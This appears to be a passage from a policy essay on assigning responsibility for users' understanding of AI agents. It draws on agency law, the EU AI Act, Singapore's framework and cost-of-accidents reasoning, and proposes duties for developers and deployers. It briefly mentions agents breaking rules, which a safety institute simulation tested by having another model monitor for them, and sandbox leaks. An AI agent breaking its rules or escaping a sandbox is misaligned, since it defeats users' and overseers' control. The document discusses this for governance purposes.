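The 2023 and 2024 editions came slightly closer, because their indicators covered whether laypeople could understand companies' accounts of risks. The 2025 edition reorganised the risk indicators, and its list no longer mentions laypeople. The loss is small, since the researchers had scored companies from documents without asking laypeople to read them.

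The Index is defensible because it assesses companies that train models, while agent developers build many of the screens that users see, and because nobody can measure comprehension from documents alone. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers agent products, but it also relies mainly on public material. A high score on either index is not evidence that users understand an agent.

Adding an indicator for comprehension to the Index might have some effect, since companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in response to it in 2024. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to rank high. They could easily ignore one indicator among 100, so a separate published score would probably do more.

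Government safety institutes have a different task. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In its simulation with GPT-6 Astra, it tested whether another AI model could spot broken rules, not whether an ordinary user could have noticed them on a screen. This is only one simulation, and other institutes may measure different things. But the institute could probably add a user study with little extra work, because it already had runs in which an agent was known to have broken a rule, and preparing such runs is a large part of the work. It could show some of them to ordinary users in the product's actual display.

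### Signs that an outsider can check

A buyer or regulator can't watch a company's meetings, but most of these causes leave something to look for.

| Cause | Sign | Change that would counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Each team thinks another one is responsible | The company names a committee or several departments when asked who answers for users' understanding | Give one person the job, a budget and the power to delay a release |
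| Staff mean different things by transparency | The company answers a question about users by pointing to open code or a report on the model | Write down the questions that users must be able to answer |
| Comprehension comes after the product | The first user test is dated after the company had settled the core features, or old runs lack the records a new display needs | Decide what the log must keep before building the agent |
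| Promotion depends on shipping | The company can't name a release that it delayed or changed because users misunderstood something | Make users' test results part of the release decision and of managers' reviews |
| No agreed measure exists | The company reports satisfaction or trust, but no correct answers | Share recorded runs, questions and marking rules |
| Researchers compete on task success | A leaderboard ranks agents without any result from human participants | Fund repeat user studies and publish their results beside accuracy and cost |
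| Indices reward disclosure | A company could earn a full score without any user reading what it published | Publish a separate score based on tests with users |
| Safety institutes concentrate on severe risks | Only experts or AI models examine the agent's record in a published evaluation | Show some of the same runs to ordinary users |

These signs can mislead. A small company may have one designer who does the job well without a title, and a large one may appoint someone who has no power to delay anything. The best evidence is therefore a dated decision, such as postponing a launch because test users misread the agent's report.

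Buyers can also change a company's priorities by asking for that evidence. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which work on explaining AI gained support inside companies once staff could point to customers who wanted it. If a school asks for user test results before signing a contract, the designer can show that request to a manager whose promotion depends on shipping the product.

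## Choosing a rule for assigning responsibility

Suppose the school asks for its surcharge back. The agent developer replies that the model never mentioned residency. The model developer doesn't control the screen, the aquarium published both prices, and the school's own finance office notes that the teacher clicked "buy". These points can all be true, so knowing who controls what the user sees doesn't settle who should have made sure the teacher understood. Deciding that requires a rule, and several plausible rules lead to different answers.

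Two familiar failures in assigning responsibility are leaving nobody accountable for a mistake and blaming whoever was closest to it.

### Too many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, which first appeared in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson applies the same idea to oil spills and bank failures in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). With AI agents, the contributors are also spread across different companies. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt cites a suggestion by Cobbe, Veale and Singh that some companies may deliberately spread responsibility along the AI supply chain.

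Thompson still holds people responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if they weren't acting in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects several common excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which would leave nobody responsible because everyone involved could say it. An agent developer therefore can't excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals hide assumptions too. Ignorance also doesn't excuse people who should have expected that kind of mistake. The agent developer could hardly have foreseen this school and this aquarium, but it should know that cheap tickets often come with conditions.

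Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are too quick to declare that nobody in a group is responsible. They may well be right about the moral question, but in practice a school with a small claim needs someone who is obliged to answer its letter.

Thompson proposes assigning someone in advance to watch for faults in how an organisation works and get them fixed. If that person neglects the job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the failure. He admits the irony of adding more people, though each has a more precisely defined task.

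### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the way a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The automated system received that reading and had shut the reactor down because of it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident.

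Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes in isolation from the display that misled them and the managers who had put off repairs. Even the presidential commission, which recommended more attention to the design of controls, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The teacher was in a similar position, with much lower stakes. The software had read a price the teacher never saw, and the click on "buy" made the purchase look like the teacher's informed decision. A good rule should make someone accountable to the school, but not a person who had no reasonable way to see the problem.

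### A duty to pass on what you know

One possible rule is to assign responsibility to whoever controls the information. Only someone who has a fact can pass it on, and a company that leaves a fact off the screen has decided for the user that it doesn't matter. The company should therefore have to disclose it. But if the duty covered only facts that a company holds, the company could avoid the duty by recording less.

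Lawyers have long dealt with this problem among people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The Restatement is an influential summary of American common law, and brokers and lawyers are agents in its sense. Section 8.11, which Kolt quotes, requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent knows that the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties.

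The words "should know" cover a company that keeps no records. A human travel agent buying the aquarium tickets might not know where the pupils live, but whether they qualify for the price is clearly material to the job. Failing to read the line above the price would be a poor defence. Human agents must also keep accounts, and Kolt notes that they must show they disclosed enough, so the school wouldn't have to prove otherwise.

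A related rule, section 8.06, would set a demanding standard for approval prompts. A human agent needs the principal's consent to do something otherwise disloyal, such as taking a commission from the seller. That consent counts only if the agent has disclosed all the material facts that the agent knows or should know would affect the principal's judgment, and only if the consent concerns a specific act or a specified type of act. By analogy, neither the prompt "Buy 56 tickets for this total?" nor a setting that allowed everything would be enough. The principal can decline to hear the details, much as the designer in the Sidecar study left the algorithm to the agent. The booking agent wasn't disloyal, so section 8.06 is useful here only as a model for writing prompts.

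### How far the duty fits software

Agency law does not bind AI agents directly, because its definition of an agent requires a person who consents. Kolt uses it as a guide to AI agents without claiming that it applies to them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review, reports that several scholars want to modify agency law before it is applied to AI agents, and that one of them, Lior, wants it to recognise computer programs as agents.

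Applying the old rules without changes could let a company reduce its liability by controlling its software less, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts independently. Kolt takes this warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver.

It is also unclear what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports its knowledge accurately, which Kolt calls open scientific questions. Most disputes about a display don't require answers to them, because an investigator can check whether a fact was in the model's input and ask whether a competent person doing the same job would have mentioned it. This test is close to the objective standards that the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, whom Kolt cites, favour for systems without intentions.

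*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, describes a user who asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to share some notes. The instruction indicated that the user didn't know the recipient well, but the agent kept the default setting of "Full Access". Whatever the model knew, both the hint and the setting were available to it, and a human assistant should have mentioned the access level. The test gives a less definite answer when the missing fact is on a page the agent never opened. Someone then has to decide how much searching was reasonable, as a court would with a travel agent.

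Penalties are a bigger obstacle. Human agents keep their principals informed partly because they could otherwise lose money, a licence or their reputation. AI agents don't, by default, care about any of these, and Kolt warns that making them care about money could create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. He also observes that the harm often comes from incompetence, as it did with the tickets, and better motivation would not fix that. The duty therefore has to fall on a company, which can pay a fine and change its software.

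That company is normally a seller, and a seller doesn't usually owe its customer the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. The school can't assume that the agent developer has a duty to inform, so a contract or a law has to create one. Some statutes already contain related duties.

Agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care, so a product sold specifically for school trips would face a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt worries that large developers would therefore leave specialised products to companies with less money to make them safe. Where the aim is to help users understand agents, a regulator could reduce that risk by requiring the same basic disclosures from both kinds of agent whenever they buy something.

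### Who knows what matters to the user

A duty to report material facts works only if someone can tell which facts are material. The residents' price is irrelevant to a school whose pupils all live in the state. On this argument, the duty should fall on whoever knows the user's situation, which here is the school.

But the school can't point out a condition it never saw. It can't list every relevant circumstance in advance either, because hardly anyone thinks about residency until they see it on a price list. The school could give the agent all the pupils' addresses, but that would mean sending children's personal data to at least two companies to avoid a surcharge. It would be simpler for the agent to show the words "residents only" and let the teacher check whether the pupils qualify.

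Kolt also discusses training agents to be uncertain about what their users want, which makes them more likely to ask. The school can reduce the number of questions by stating beforehand what it cares about, such as total cost, accessibility and any conditions on discounts. Stating these priorities is a reasonable duty for a deployer, and it doesn't require the school to design a screen.

### The cheapest way to prevent the mistake

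In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do so by making the party that could prevent an accident most cheaply pay for the harm. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever doing so costs less than the harm.

In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 group bookings a year, and 1% of them lead to a surcharge that leaves the customer $200 worse off than if they had known the right price. The yearly loss is $20,000. Any of three measures would prevent 80% of the surcharges. The agent developer could show the conditions on each price for $5,000 a year, and each customer would spend five seconds reading them. Customers could check the venue's price list themselves, which takes three minutes. Or 400 venues could redesign their websites at $300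 a year each. Customers' time is worth $30 an hour.

| Who acts | Yearly cost with 10,000 bookings | Net gain with 10,000 bookings | Net gain with 1,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | $5,417 | $10,583 | −$3,442 |
| Customers | $15,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Venues | $120,000 | −$104,000 | −$118,400 |

With 10,000 bookings a year, the agent developer should act, because it pays for the work once and every customer benefits. With 1,000, the developer's costs exceed the savings, and customers do slightly better by checking for themselves. The developer becomes the better choice above about 3,430 bookings. Calabresi's argument therefore supports giving most of the duty to developers of widely used agents, and less of it to someone who builds an agent for a single office.

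Real costs are hard to find. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a partial solution, which is to ask who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison. A regulator can often answer that question without exact figures. For example, an agent developer has records of thousands of bookings and can test a new line of text, while a teacher sees only one booking.

The more serious danger is that whoever does the calculation will treat users' time as free. In the example, customers' checking would then appear to cost nothing and produce a net gain of $16,000, compared with $11,000 for the developer's line. Users would appear to be the cheapest preventers of almost any mistake, only because nobody pays them to check.

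Kolt proposes a similar test for legal liability, based on each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The evidence would include the party's access to information about the agent, its power to change the agent, and its technical and financial means. The two criteria can favour different parties. A small agent developer may be best placed to add the missing line but unable to compensate for a large loss, while the model developer has enough money but doesn't control the screen.

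### Profit, and the case for leaving it to users

Profit is a better guide to who should pay for the work on an interface than to who should do it. People who gain from an activity should arguably bear its costs, since otherwise they will do too much of it. But nearly everyone gained from the booking. Both developers earned fees, the aquarium sold 56 tickets and the school saved staff time. Profit also doesn't show who could have fixed the display, and the developer of a free open-source agent may earn nothing.

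The same reasoning can put the burden on the user. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law keeps people who act through agents from escaping the consequences of their choices. Here the school is the principal. That seems right between the school and the aquarium, which shouldn't lose money over software a customer chose. The school can owe the aquarium the surcharge and still have a claim against the agent developer.

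There is a good case for going further and making users responsible for understanding the agent as well. They choose the tool, they can learn how it behaves, and they know what they want. If developers were responsible for every misunderstanding, they would probably protect themselves with warnings and approval prompts that users don't read. Users also differ, and many would happily accept an occasional surcharge in return for an agent that doesn't bother them.

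This case holds only if users can quickly find the relevant fact, in words they understand, before the action becomes irreversible. They also need a real choice of tool or settings, and they have to know which decisions they have taken on. Mistakes must come to light soon enough, and often enough, for users to learn from them.

A programmer who switches off approvals in Claude Code meets most of these conditions, although even programmers can miss silent defects. The teacher meets almost none of the conditions, because the school chose the agent, the estimate left out the residency condition, and the mistake became visible only at the aquarium's entrance. Leaving the teacher responsible would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

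The answer would be different if the estimate had shown "residents only" beside the price, because the teacher would have had the fact, the knowledge to interpret it and time to act.

### Someone with nothing to sell

Agent developers have commercial reasons to neglect whether users understand their agents and to judge their own interfaces generously. That is an argument for giving responsibility for the interfaces to someone whose income doesn't depend on selling the agent.

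Independence has drawbacks, though. Thompson wants the people who oversee an organisation to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he acknowledges that these aims conflict. Much of the useful knowledge comes from working inside the organisation and from colleagues there, while independence means keeping a distance from them. An outsider designing the booking agent's display wouldn't know what the software discards. Someone who loses nothing when the agent fails may also have little reason to do the job well.

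The conflict is smallest in testing. A tester who has the record of a run and the correct answers doesn't need to know how the company built the agent to find out whether teachers notice the residency condition. A financial stake also does the most damage in testing, because an agent developer that ran the tests would be evaluating its own work.

### Every rule applied to the booking

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they would have had to do | Main weakness in this case |
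|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the information | The agent developer, and the model developer for the reasoning | Report the non-resident price that the software had read | Neither knows where the pupils live |
| A human agent's duty to inform, transferred to a company | The agent developer | State the ticket type and its conditions before buying | It is unclear how far the agent should search if the price is on another page |
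| Whoever knows the user's situation | The school | Tell the agent to check the conditions on discounts | Nobody thinks of residency before seeing the price list |
| Whoever can prevent the mistake most cheaply | The agent developer if it handles many bookings, otherwise the teacher | Add a line to the estimate, or check the price list | The teacher's time can look free |
| Whoever profits | Both developers, the aquarium and the school | Share the cost of prevention | Nobody gets a specific task |
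| The user | The teacher | Ask whether another price existed | Nothing on the screen suggested one |
| Someone with no stake in sales | An independent designer or tester | Discover before release that teachers miss pricing conditions | An outsider can't show or test what the software never recorded |

The agent developer appears in four of the seven rows, but these are weaker support than they seem because three rest on the same two facts, that the developer had the price list and controlled the estimate. If another company has the price list and controls the estimate, it should have the duty instead. A business that writes its own agent's instructions and designs its own screens on a platform would take on much of the responsibility that the table assigns to the agent developer.

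The remaining disagreement is mostly about different jobs, so it makes more sense to divide the duty by function than to choose one rule for all of it. The school is the best judge of what matters to it, but that doesn't equip it to keep a log. An outsider's independence is valuable for judging the display, but much less so for saving a web page.

### Recording, explaining, displaying, testing

The agent developer should record what the agent does, because its software already handles the model's input and the results from tools. The model developer has to supply the information only it has, including which model actually ran and a usable account of the model's reasoning.

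Explaining means identifying the choices that could change the result and saying what the alternatives were. It is the hardest function to assign because it depends on three parties. The model developer can train the model to state its assumptions, the agent developer can check those statements against the record, and the deployer can say what its users care about. The agent developer should answer for the explanation because it can combine all three contributions. Its responsibility should be smaller when the model developer withholds the reasoning or the deployer gives no guidance, but it should still answer for failing to report a price condition that was in its own log.

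The agent developer should also supply a display that works without setup, since it can spread the cost over all its users. It need not be the only designer, because once a good record exists, a deployer or an independent designer may well build a better display for teachers. A deployer that hides details or switches off a prompt should be responsible for what its staff miss as a result.

People who gain nothing from the sale should do the testing. They need the agent developer's records, but they should choose the runs and write the questions themselves. The argument from profit is most useful here, because the companies that earn money from the agent can pay for tests that they don't control.

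Dividing the work like this could recreate the problem of many hands, because it involves four functions and even more parties. Thompson's answer is to define each task precisely enough that someone is responsible for each failure. The school also needs a single party to complain to. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, the agent developer would answer to the school for the model and any helper agents, and could then pursue the model developer. The school wouldn't have to work out which company's software lost the price.

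Under this division, the agent developer is responsible if its software never saved the non-resident price or if the agent's account left it out. The school is responsible if the account mentions the price but the school's settings hide it from teachers. The school should also pay the surcharge itself if the estimate states the condition clearly, independent tests show that nearly all teachers notice it, and this teacher buys the tickets anyway.

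## Setting the duties of developers and deployers

A law or contract has to set out the duties, because dividing up the work doesn't oblige anyone to do it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already includes some of them, but most apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the school's booking agent isn't one.

### Five articles of the EU AI Act

The Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider supplies an AI system under its own name, so an agent's provider is normally its developer. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the school would be the deployer, and a teacher following its instructions wouldn't count as a separate one. A parent booking a family outing would have no deployer's duties, because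 the Act exempts purely personal use, but the provider's duties would remain. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding school admissions and assessing whether someone should get a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

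The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a set of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. A summary by the law firm COBALT, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, stresses that the delay doesn't apply to the transparency duties in Article 50.

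| Article | Who owes what to whom | Which agents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider owes the deployer a system whose output it can interpret, with clear instructions that cover the system's limits and its logs | High-risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | The provider must make the system one that people can oversee effectively, including through suitable "human-machine interface tools" | High-risk | Same dates |
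| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to decide about them | High-risk | Same dates |
| 50(1) | The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Any agent that deals directly with people, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer owes a person whom a decision seriously affects a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Most Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |

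Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an interface that lets people understand an AI system. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The CV-screening agent from the flowchart study would be high-risk if an employer used it to hire. Its provider would then have to give recruiters a way to notice that it had accepted a fictional place as a European location, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many recruiters must notice the error.

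Article 26 of the EU AI Act entitles a rejected applicant to know that an AI system was involved, and Article 86 entitles them to an explanation, but the employer can explain only what it can learn from the instructions and the log. If the agent developer never recorded why the agent accepted one location and rejected another, the employer will be able to explain little.

The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter and formally took effect in August 2026. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer who receives an Article 86 request before then would have a good argument for refusing it.

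The high-risk rules will apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agent products change every few weeks, so much will depend on whether a new model or a revised screen counts as a significant change.

### What the Act requires of a booking agent

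Buying aquarium tickets isn't on the Annex III list. The agent isn't a safety component of a product either. The Omnibus now excludes from safety components any system used solely for convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 therefore impose no duties on the agent developer or the school.

Article 50 does apply. The European Commission expects agents that make bookings and purchases to disclose both that they are AI and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If the agent emailed the aquarium's booking office, the staff would have to be told that an AI was writing for the school.

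The teacher would get a reminder too, because the Commission says agents should identify themselves again to the person instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. Those are the right moments for a disclosure, but the agent needs to disclose only that it is an AI, which the teacher already knew. Article 50 even has an exception for when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.

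The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output and avoid overreliance. Knowing that the other party is an AI may well do that for someone chatting with a company's customer service, but it adds almost nothing for someone who has deliberately started an agent.

The school has one relevant duty under Article 4, which covers all AI. It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, considering their experience and the context in which they use the system. The original article required organisations to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Omnibus weakened this requirement and added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. A short course on what agents are would probably be enough to meet the duty, even if it never mentioned checking the conditions on a price.

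Both the developer and the school could therefore comply with the Act in full, and the school would still owe the surcharge.

### Consumer law, Singapore's framework and developers' promises

General consumer law may cover some of these cases. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it omits or hides material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision about a purchase. A missing price condition seems to be a good example. The school couldn't rely on the directive, because it isn't a consumer, but a parent might. It is harder to say which trader left the condition out, because the aquarium published it and the agent developer sold the parent an agent, not tickets. The directive is an uncertain basis for a claim until a court or regulator decides how it applies to an agent's report.

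Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has issued guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, lists the framework's four parts: limiting what agents can do and access, making people accountable through checkpoints that need human approval, applying technical controls such as testing, and "enabling end-user responsibility" through transparency and training.

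Singapore's framework goes further than Article 50 in what users should learn. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should at least inform users of an agent's range of actions, its access to data and the users' own responsibilities. Users would learn from the first two what the agent can touch and, in part, what it may do next. The teacher would have learned that the agent could buy tickets, but not what it had assumed about the pupils.

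The third item could work against users. A notice that "you are responsible for checking prices and conditions" would meet the baseline, and the agent developer could cite it in response to the school's complaint. Telling users about their responsibilities is fair only if the product also gives them what they need to meet those responsibilities.

Developers have published their own principles, which are closer to what users need. Anthropic recommends that product developers give users "trustworthy visibility" and simple ways to step in. OpenAI says it wants to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. Shavit and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, proposed making an agent's activity legible and letting users interrupt it, and Feng and colleagues later traced two of their own interface patterns to these practices.

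Users cannot enforce any of these statements. They set no measurable target, and a company can revise them whenever it likes. Anthropic could hide file names in Claude Code and still maintain that users had trustworthy visibility, because one keystroke would reveal the names. A more useful commitment would be that nine out of ten ordinary users in a test can name the condition attached to a purchase before they approve it. If a company published that commitment, people could tell whether it had failed to meet it.

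### Choosing what to regulate first

Feng and colleagues propose that regulators write rules for the interface itself. This has precedents. Marketing emails in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Canada must offer a simple way to unsubscribe, and disability law in North America and Europe requires interfaces that people with impaired sight or movement can use. Interface rules can also force changes to the underlying system. For example, a company that has to show users whether a sandbox is intact must first build a way to detect breaks.

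They mainly recommend starting with the patterns that companies have the weakest usability reasons to build. The sandbox display comes first because few products report the sandbox's condition, such as its age or any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out of it.

Besides incentives, a regulator has to consider how much harm the missing information does, and to whom. The state of the sandbox matters a good deal to a company whose agent can run commands on its computers, but very little to a teacher using an agent to buy tickets. A short note of the agent's assumptions would rank near the top on both incentives and harm, since buyers rarely notice when it is missing and mistakes about assumptions cost ordinary users money.

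Incentives also change, as Claude Code's shorter display showed. A regulator that follows this recommendation should therefore review its priorities every year or so and look for features that companies have recently removed.

Feng and colleagues also want regulators to learn from the rules against dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. They recommend bringing engineers, lawyers and designers together early, and testing a rule's effects on users in case it backfires. When European privacy law required websites to get consent, for example, many added cookie banners with a bright button for accepting everything and a much longer process for refusing. A rule that an agent "must obtain approval" could easily lead to similar designs. Finally, they recommend preparing safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that a required feature exists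 and works.

### A model in which full explanations backfire

Mandates could also do harm through the market. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two competing firms whose products rely on AI, for example to decide on loans. A regulator sets a level of explanation between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), and both firms must provide it. The firms then choose their quality and, after that, their prices. Leaving aside the basic value of having the product, a customer's benefit from buying it is:

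θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that doesn't suit them. In it, d is the distance between the explanation the customer needs and the kind the firm offers, t is how much this mismatch bothers customers, and ξ is the level of explanation. At ξ = 1 the firm explains everything and the mismatch disappears.

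But the mismatch in how firms explain their decisions also protects their profits, because each firm can charge more to customers who prefer its way. As explanations become complete, customers lose that reason to prefer one firm, so the firms cut their prices until those prices no longer cover what they spend on quality. The firms then leave the market, and their customers lose both the product and the explanations.

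Solving the model numerically shows when this happens. Suppose customers choose mainly by explanation, the worst possible mismatch costs a customer $100, and the firms explain in different ways. Each firm then spends $1 on quality for every customer in the market, and the firms split the customers equally.

| Required level of explanation | Price | Each firm's profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
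| 70% | $30 | $14 |
| 90% | $10 | $4 |
| 98% | $2 | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | −$1 |

Raising the level from 70% to 90% leaves the average customer $25 better off, $20 from lower prices and $5 from explanations that fit better. Customers keep gaining as the level rises to 98%. They lose only when the regulator requires 100% and the firms give up.

If both firms explain in the same way, the model has no stable outcome above a certain level. Mohammadi and colleagues treat this as another way a mandate can hurt everyone. That seems too strong, because without a stable outcome the model doesn't predict what customers would get.

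The paper's other results support regulation more than its title does. Compared with a voluntary rule, which lets each firm opt out, a mandate set at the best level generally raises total welfare (profits plus customers' benefits). The mandate makes no difference where customers care little about explanations. When customers choose by explanation, at most one firm opts in under the voluntary rule, and its rival's customers get no explanation. The mandate also gives every customer the same level of explanation, which a voluntary rule can't guarantee.

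For agents, the model's most important assumption is that customers can judge an explanation before they buy. With the numbers above, unregulated firms would explain 96% of each decision to win customers. Staufer and colleagues found that only ten of 30 agents showed both their reasoning and a detailed trace, so competition doesn't seem to push real developers that far. If buyers can't tell which agent explains itself better, explanations won't set off a price war, but competition won't lead firms to provide them either. The model also treats an explanation as something customers like, whereas the residency note would have saved the school money.

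Two other assumptions make mandates look better than they are: that explanations cost firms nothing to produce, and that rivals can't learn anything from them. Relaxing either would strengthen the case for a modest requirement. Mohammadi and colleagues have a good argument against requiring complete explanations, which users would struggle to read anyway, but little argument against a duty to mention a price condition.

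### The objection about friction

Developers' most practical objection is that mandatory approvals slow people down without making them safer. Anthropic is right to oppose a rule that requires approval of every action, because people stop reading frequent prompts.

The objection doesn't apply to every mandate. A rule can limit prompts to the rare actions that the user can't easily undo. It can also require information that doesn't interrupt the user or need a click, such as a residency note beside the price.

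Anthropic's more general worry, that lawmakers will fix a particular design in place, is reasonable too, since a screen that works in 2026 may be obsolete in two years. Lawmakers should specify what users must be able to find out and leave the design to the company. The European Commission already does something similar. On the web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it says providers can decide how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as long as they take the guidelines into account. The weakness of this approach is that a company can declare its own design adequate. Anyone can check a label reading "AI", but somebody has to test a summary of an agent's assumptions on users to find out whether it is adequate.

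Small developers have a separate complaint, because the same work costs them more per user. The Omnibus lets smaller companies use simplified documentation, and a duty about interfaces could similarly require full user testing only for widely used agents. The duty to mention a condition that the agent has already read should apply to everyone, since meeting it doesn't require a research department.

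### A draft duty for each party

The following duties would close most of the gap for ordinary agents. A legislature could adopt them, and a buyer could put them in a contract now.

A model developer must:

1. tell the agent developer which model handled each request, and give notice before changing it;
2. pass on the assumptions that the model stated while working, in a form that users can read, even if it keeps the full reasoning secret;
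3. publish how often the model fails to mention something that influenced its answer, and how it measured this.

An agent developer must:

1. record what the user asked, what the model received, what the tools returned and what the agent did, keep the record for at least six months and give the user a copy on request;
2. before any action that the user can't easily undo, state the action, its cost and the few conditions or assumptions most likely to change the user's mind, with the alternative to each;
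3. report every step that the agent skipped, failed to complete or couldn't check;
4. show what the agent can reach, and provide a control that stops one task without stopping others;
5. answer to the user and the deployer for all of this, whoever supplied the model and the tools.

A deployer must:

1. keep the agent developer's statements visible to the people who approve actions, or accept responsibility for what they miss;
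2. tell the agent in advance what its users care about, such as total cost and conditions on discounts;
3. give staff the training, time and authority to question the agent and stop it;
4. name a person to whom users can take a complaint.

For the school trip, the agent developer's second duty would produce something like "50 child tickets at the state residents' price; non-residents pay more", which the teacher could deal with in a few seconds. A parent using the same agent at home would have no deployer, so the agent developer would owe its duties directly to the parent.

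People could disagree about what is "most likely to change the user's mind." They would disagree less if the standard were what a competent person doing the same job would have mentioned. Such a person would read the whole price list but wouldn't phone the aquarium to ask about unpublished discounts.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is probably long enough for someone to notice the surcharge on a school trip. Keeping logs also means storing personal data for longer, so the record should leave out whatever the task didn't need, and people's rights under privacy law should still apply.

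The model developer's second duty is the most likely to meet resistance, although a list of stated assumptions reveals far less than the full reasoning would. The list will be incomplete, so the agent developer has to check it against its own record.

### How companies could avoid the duties

The easiest way for a company to evade a duty to disclose is to add a general disclaimer. "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" applies to every answer the agent gives and does not identify any particular mistake. The law should treat such a disclaimer as irrelevant to whether the company disclosed a specific fact that its software had read.

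Disclaimers can also have formal legal effect. Suppose the school asks its booking agent to sort applications for a teaching post. That is a high-risk use, and if the agent's developer never intended it, Article 25 makes the school the provider, with a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the developer, as the original provider, to help by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access. But this requirement does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It is fair that developers need not support a use they have ruled out. However, the exemption takes only one sentence to claim, so most developers of general agents will presumably include it, and the school will be left with duties it can't carry out. The exemption would be safer if developers lost it by advertising the agent for hiring, or by continuing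 to charge a customer they knew was using it that way.

A company can also put the information in a setting that hardly anyone finds. Claude Code's reasoning summaries, now off by default, are an example. Feng and colleagues discuss the same trick with an agent's memory and suggest a rule on the number of clicks it takes to reach the controls. They call for a minimum number, but presumably mean a maximum. Clicks are easy to count, but a company can meet the limit with an icon that nobody recognises. A regulator could also ask what share of users have ever opened the setting. The few facts that might change a decision should appear beside the button that commits the user, not in a setting.

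A company can also disclose too much. An agent developer worried about liability might list all 40 assumptions behind the school trip and put residency 31st, so the draft asks for "the few" most likely to matter. The full list can stay one click away, but listing an assumption there shouldn't count as telling the teacher about it.

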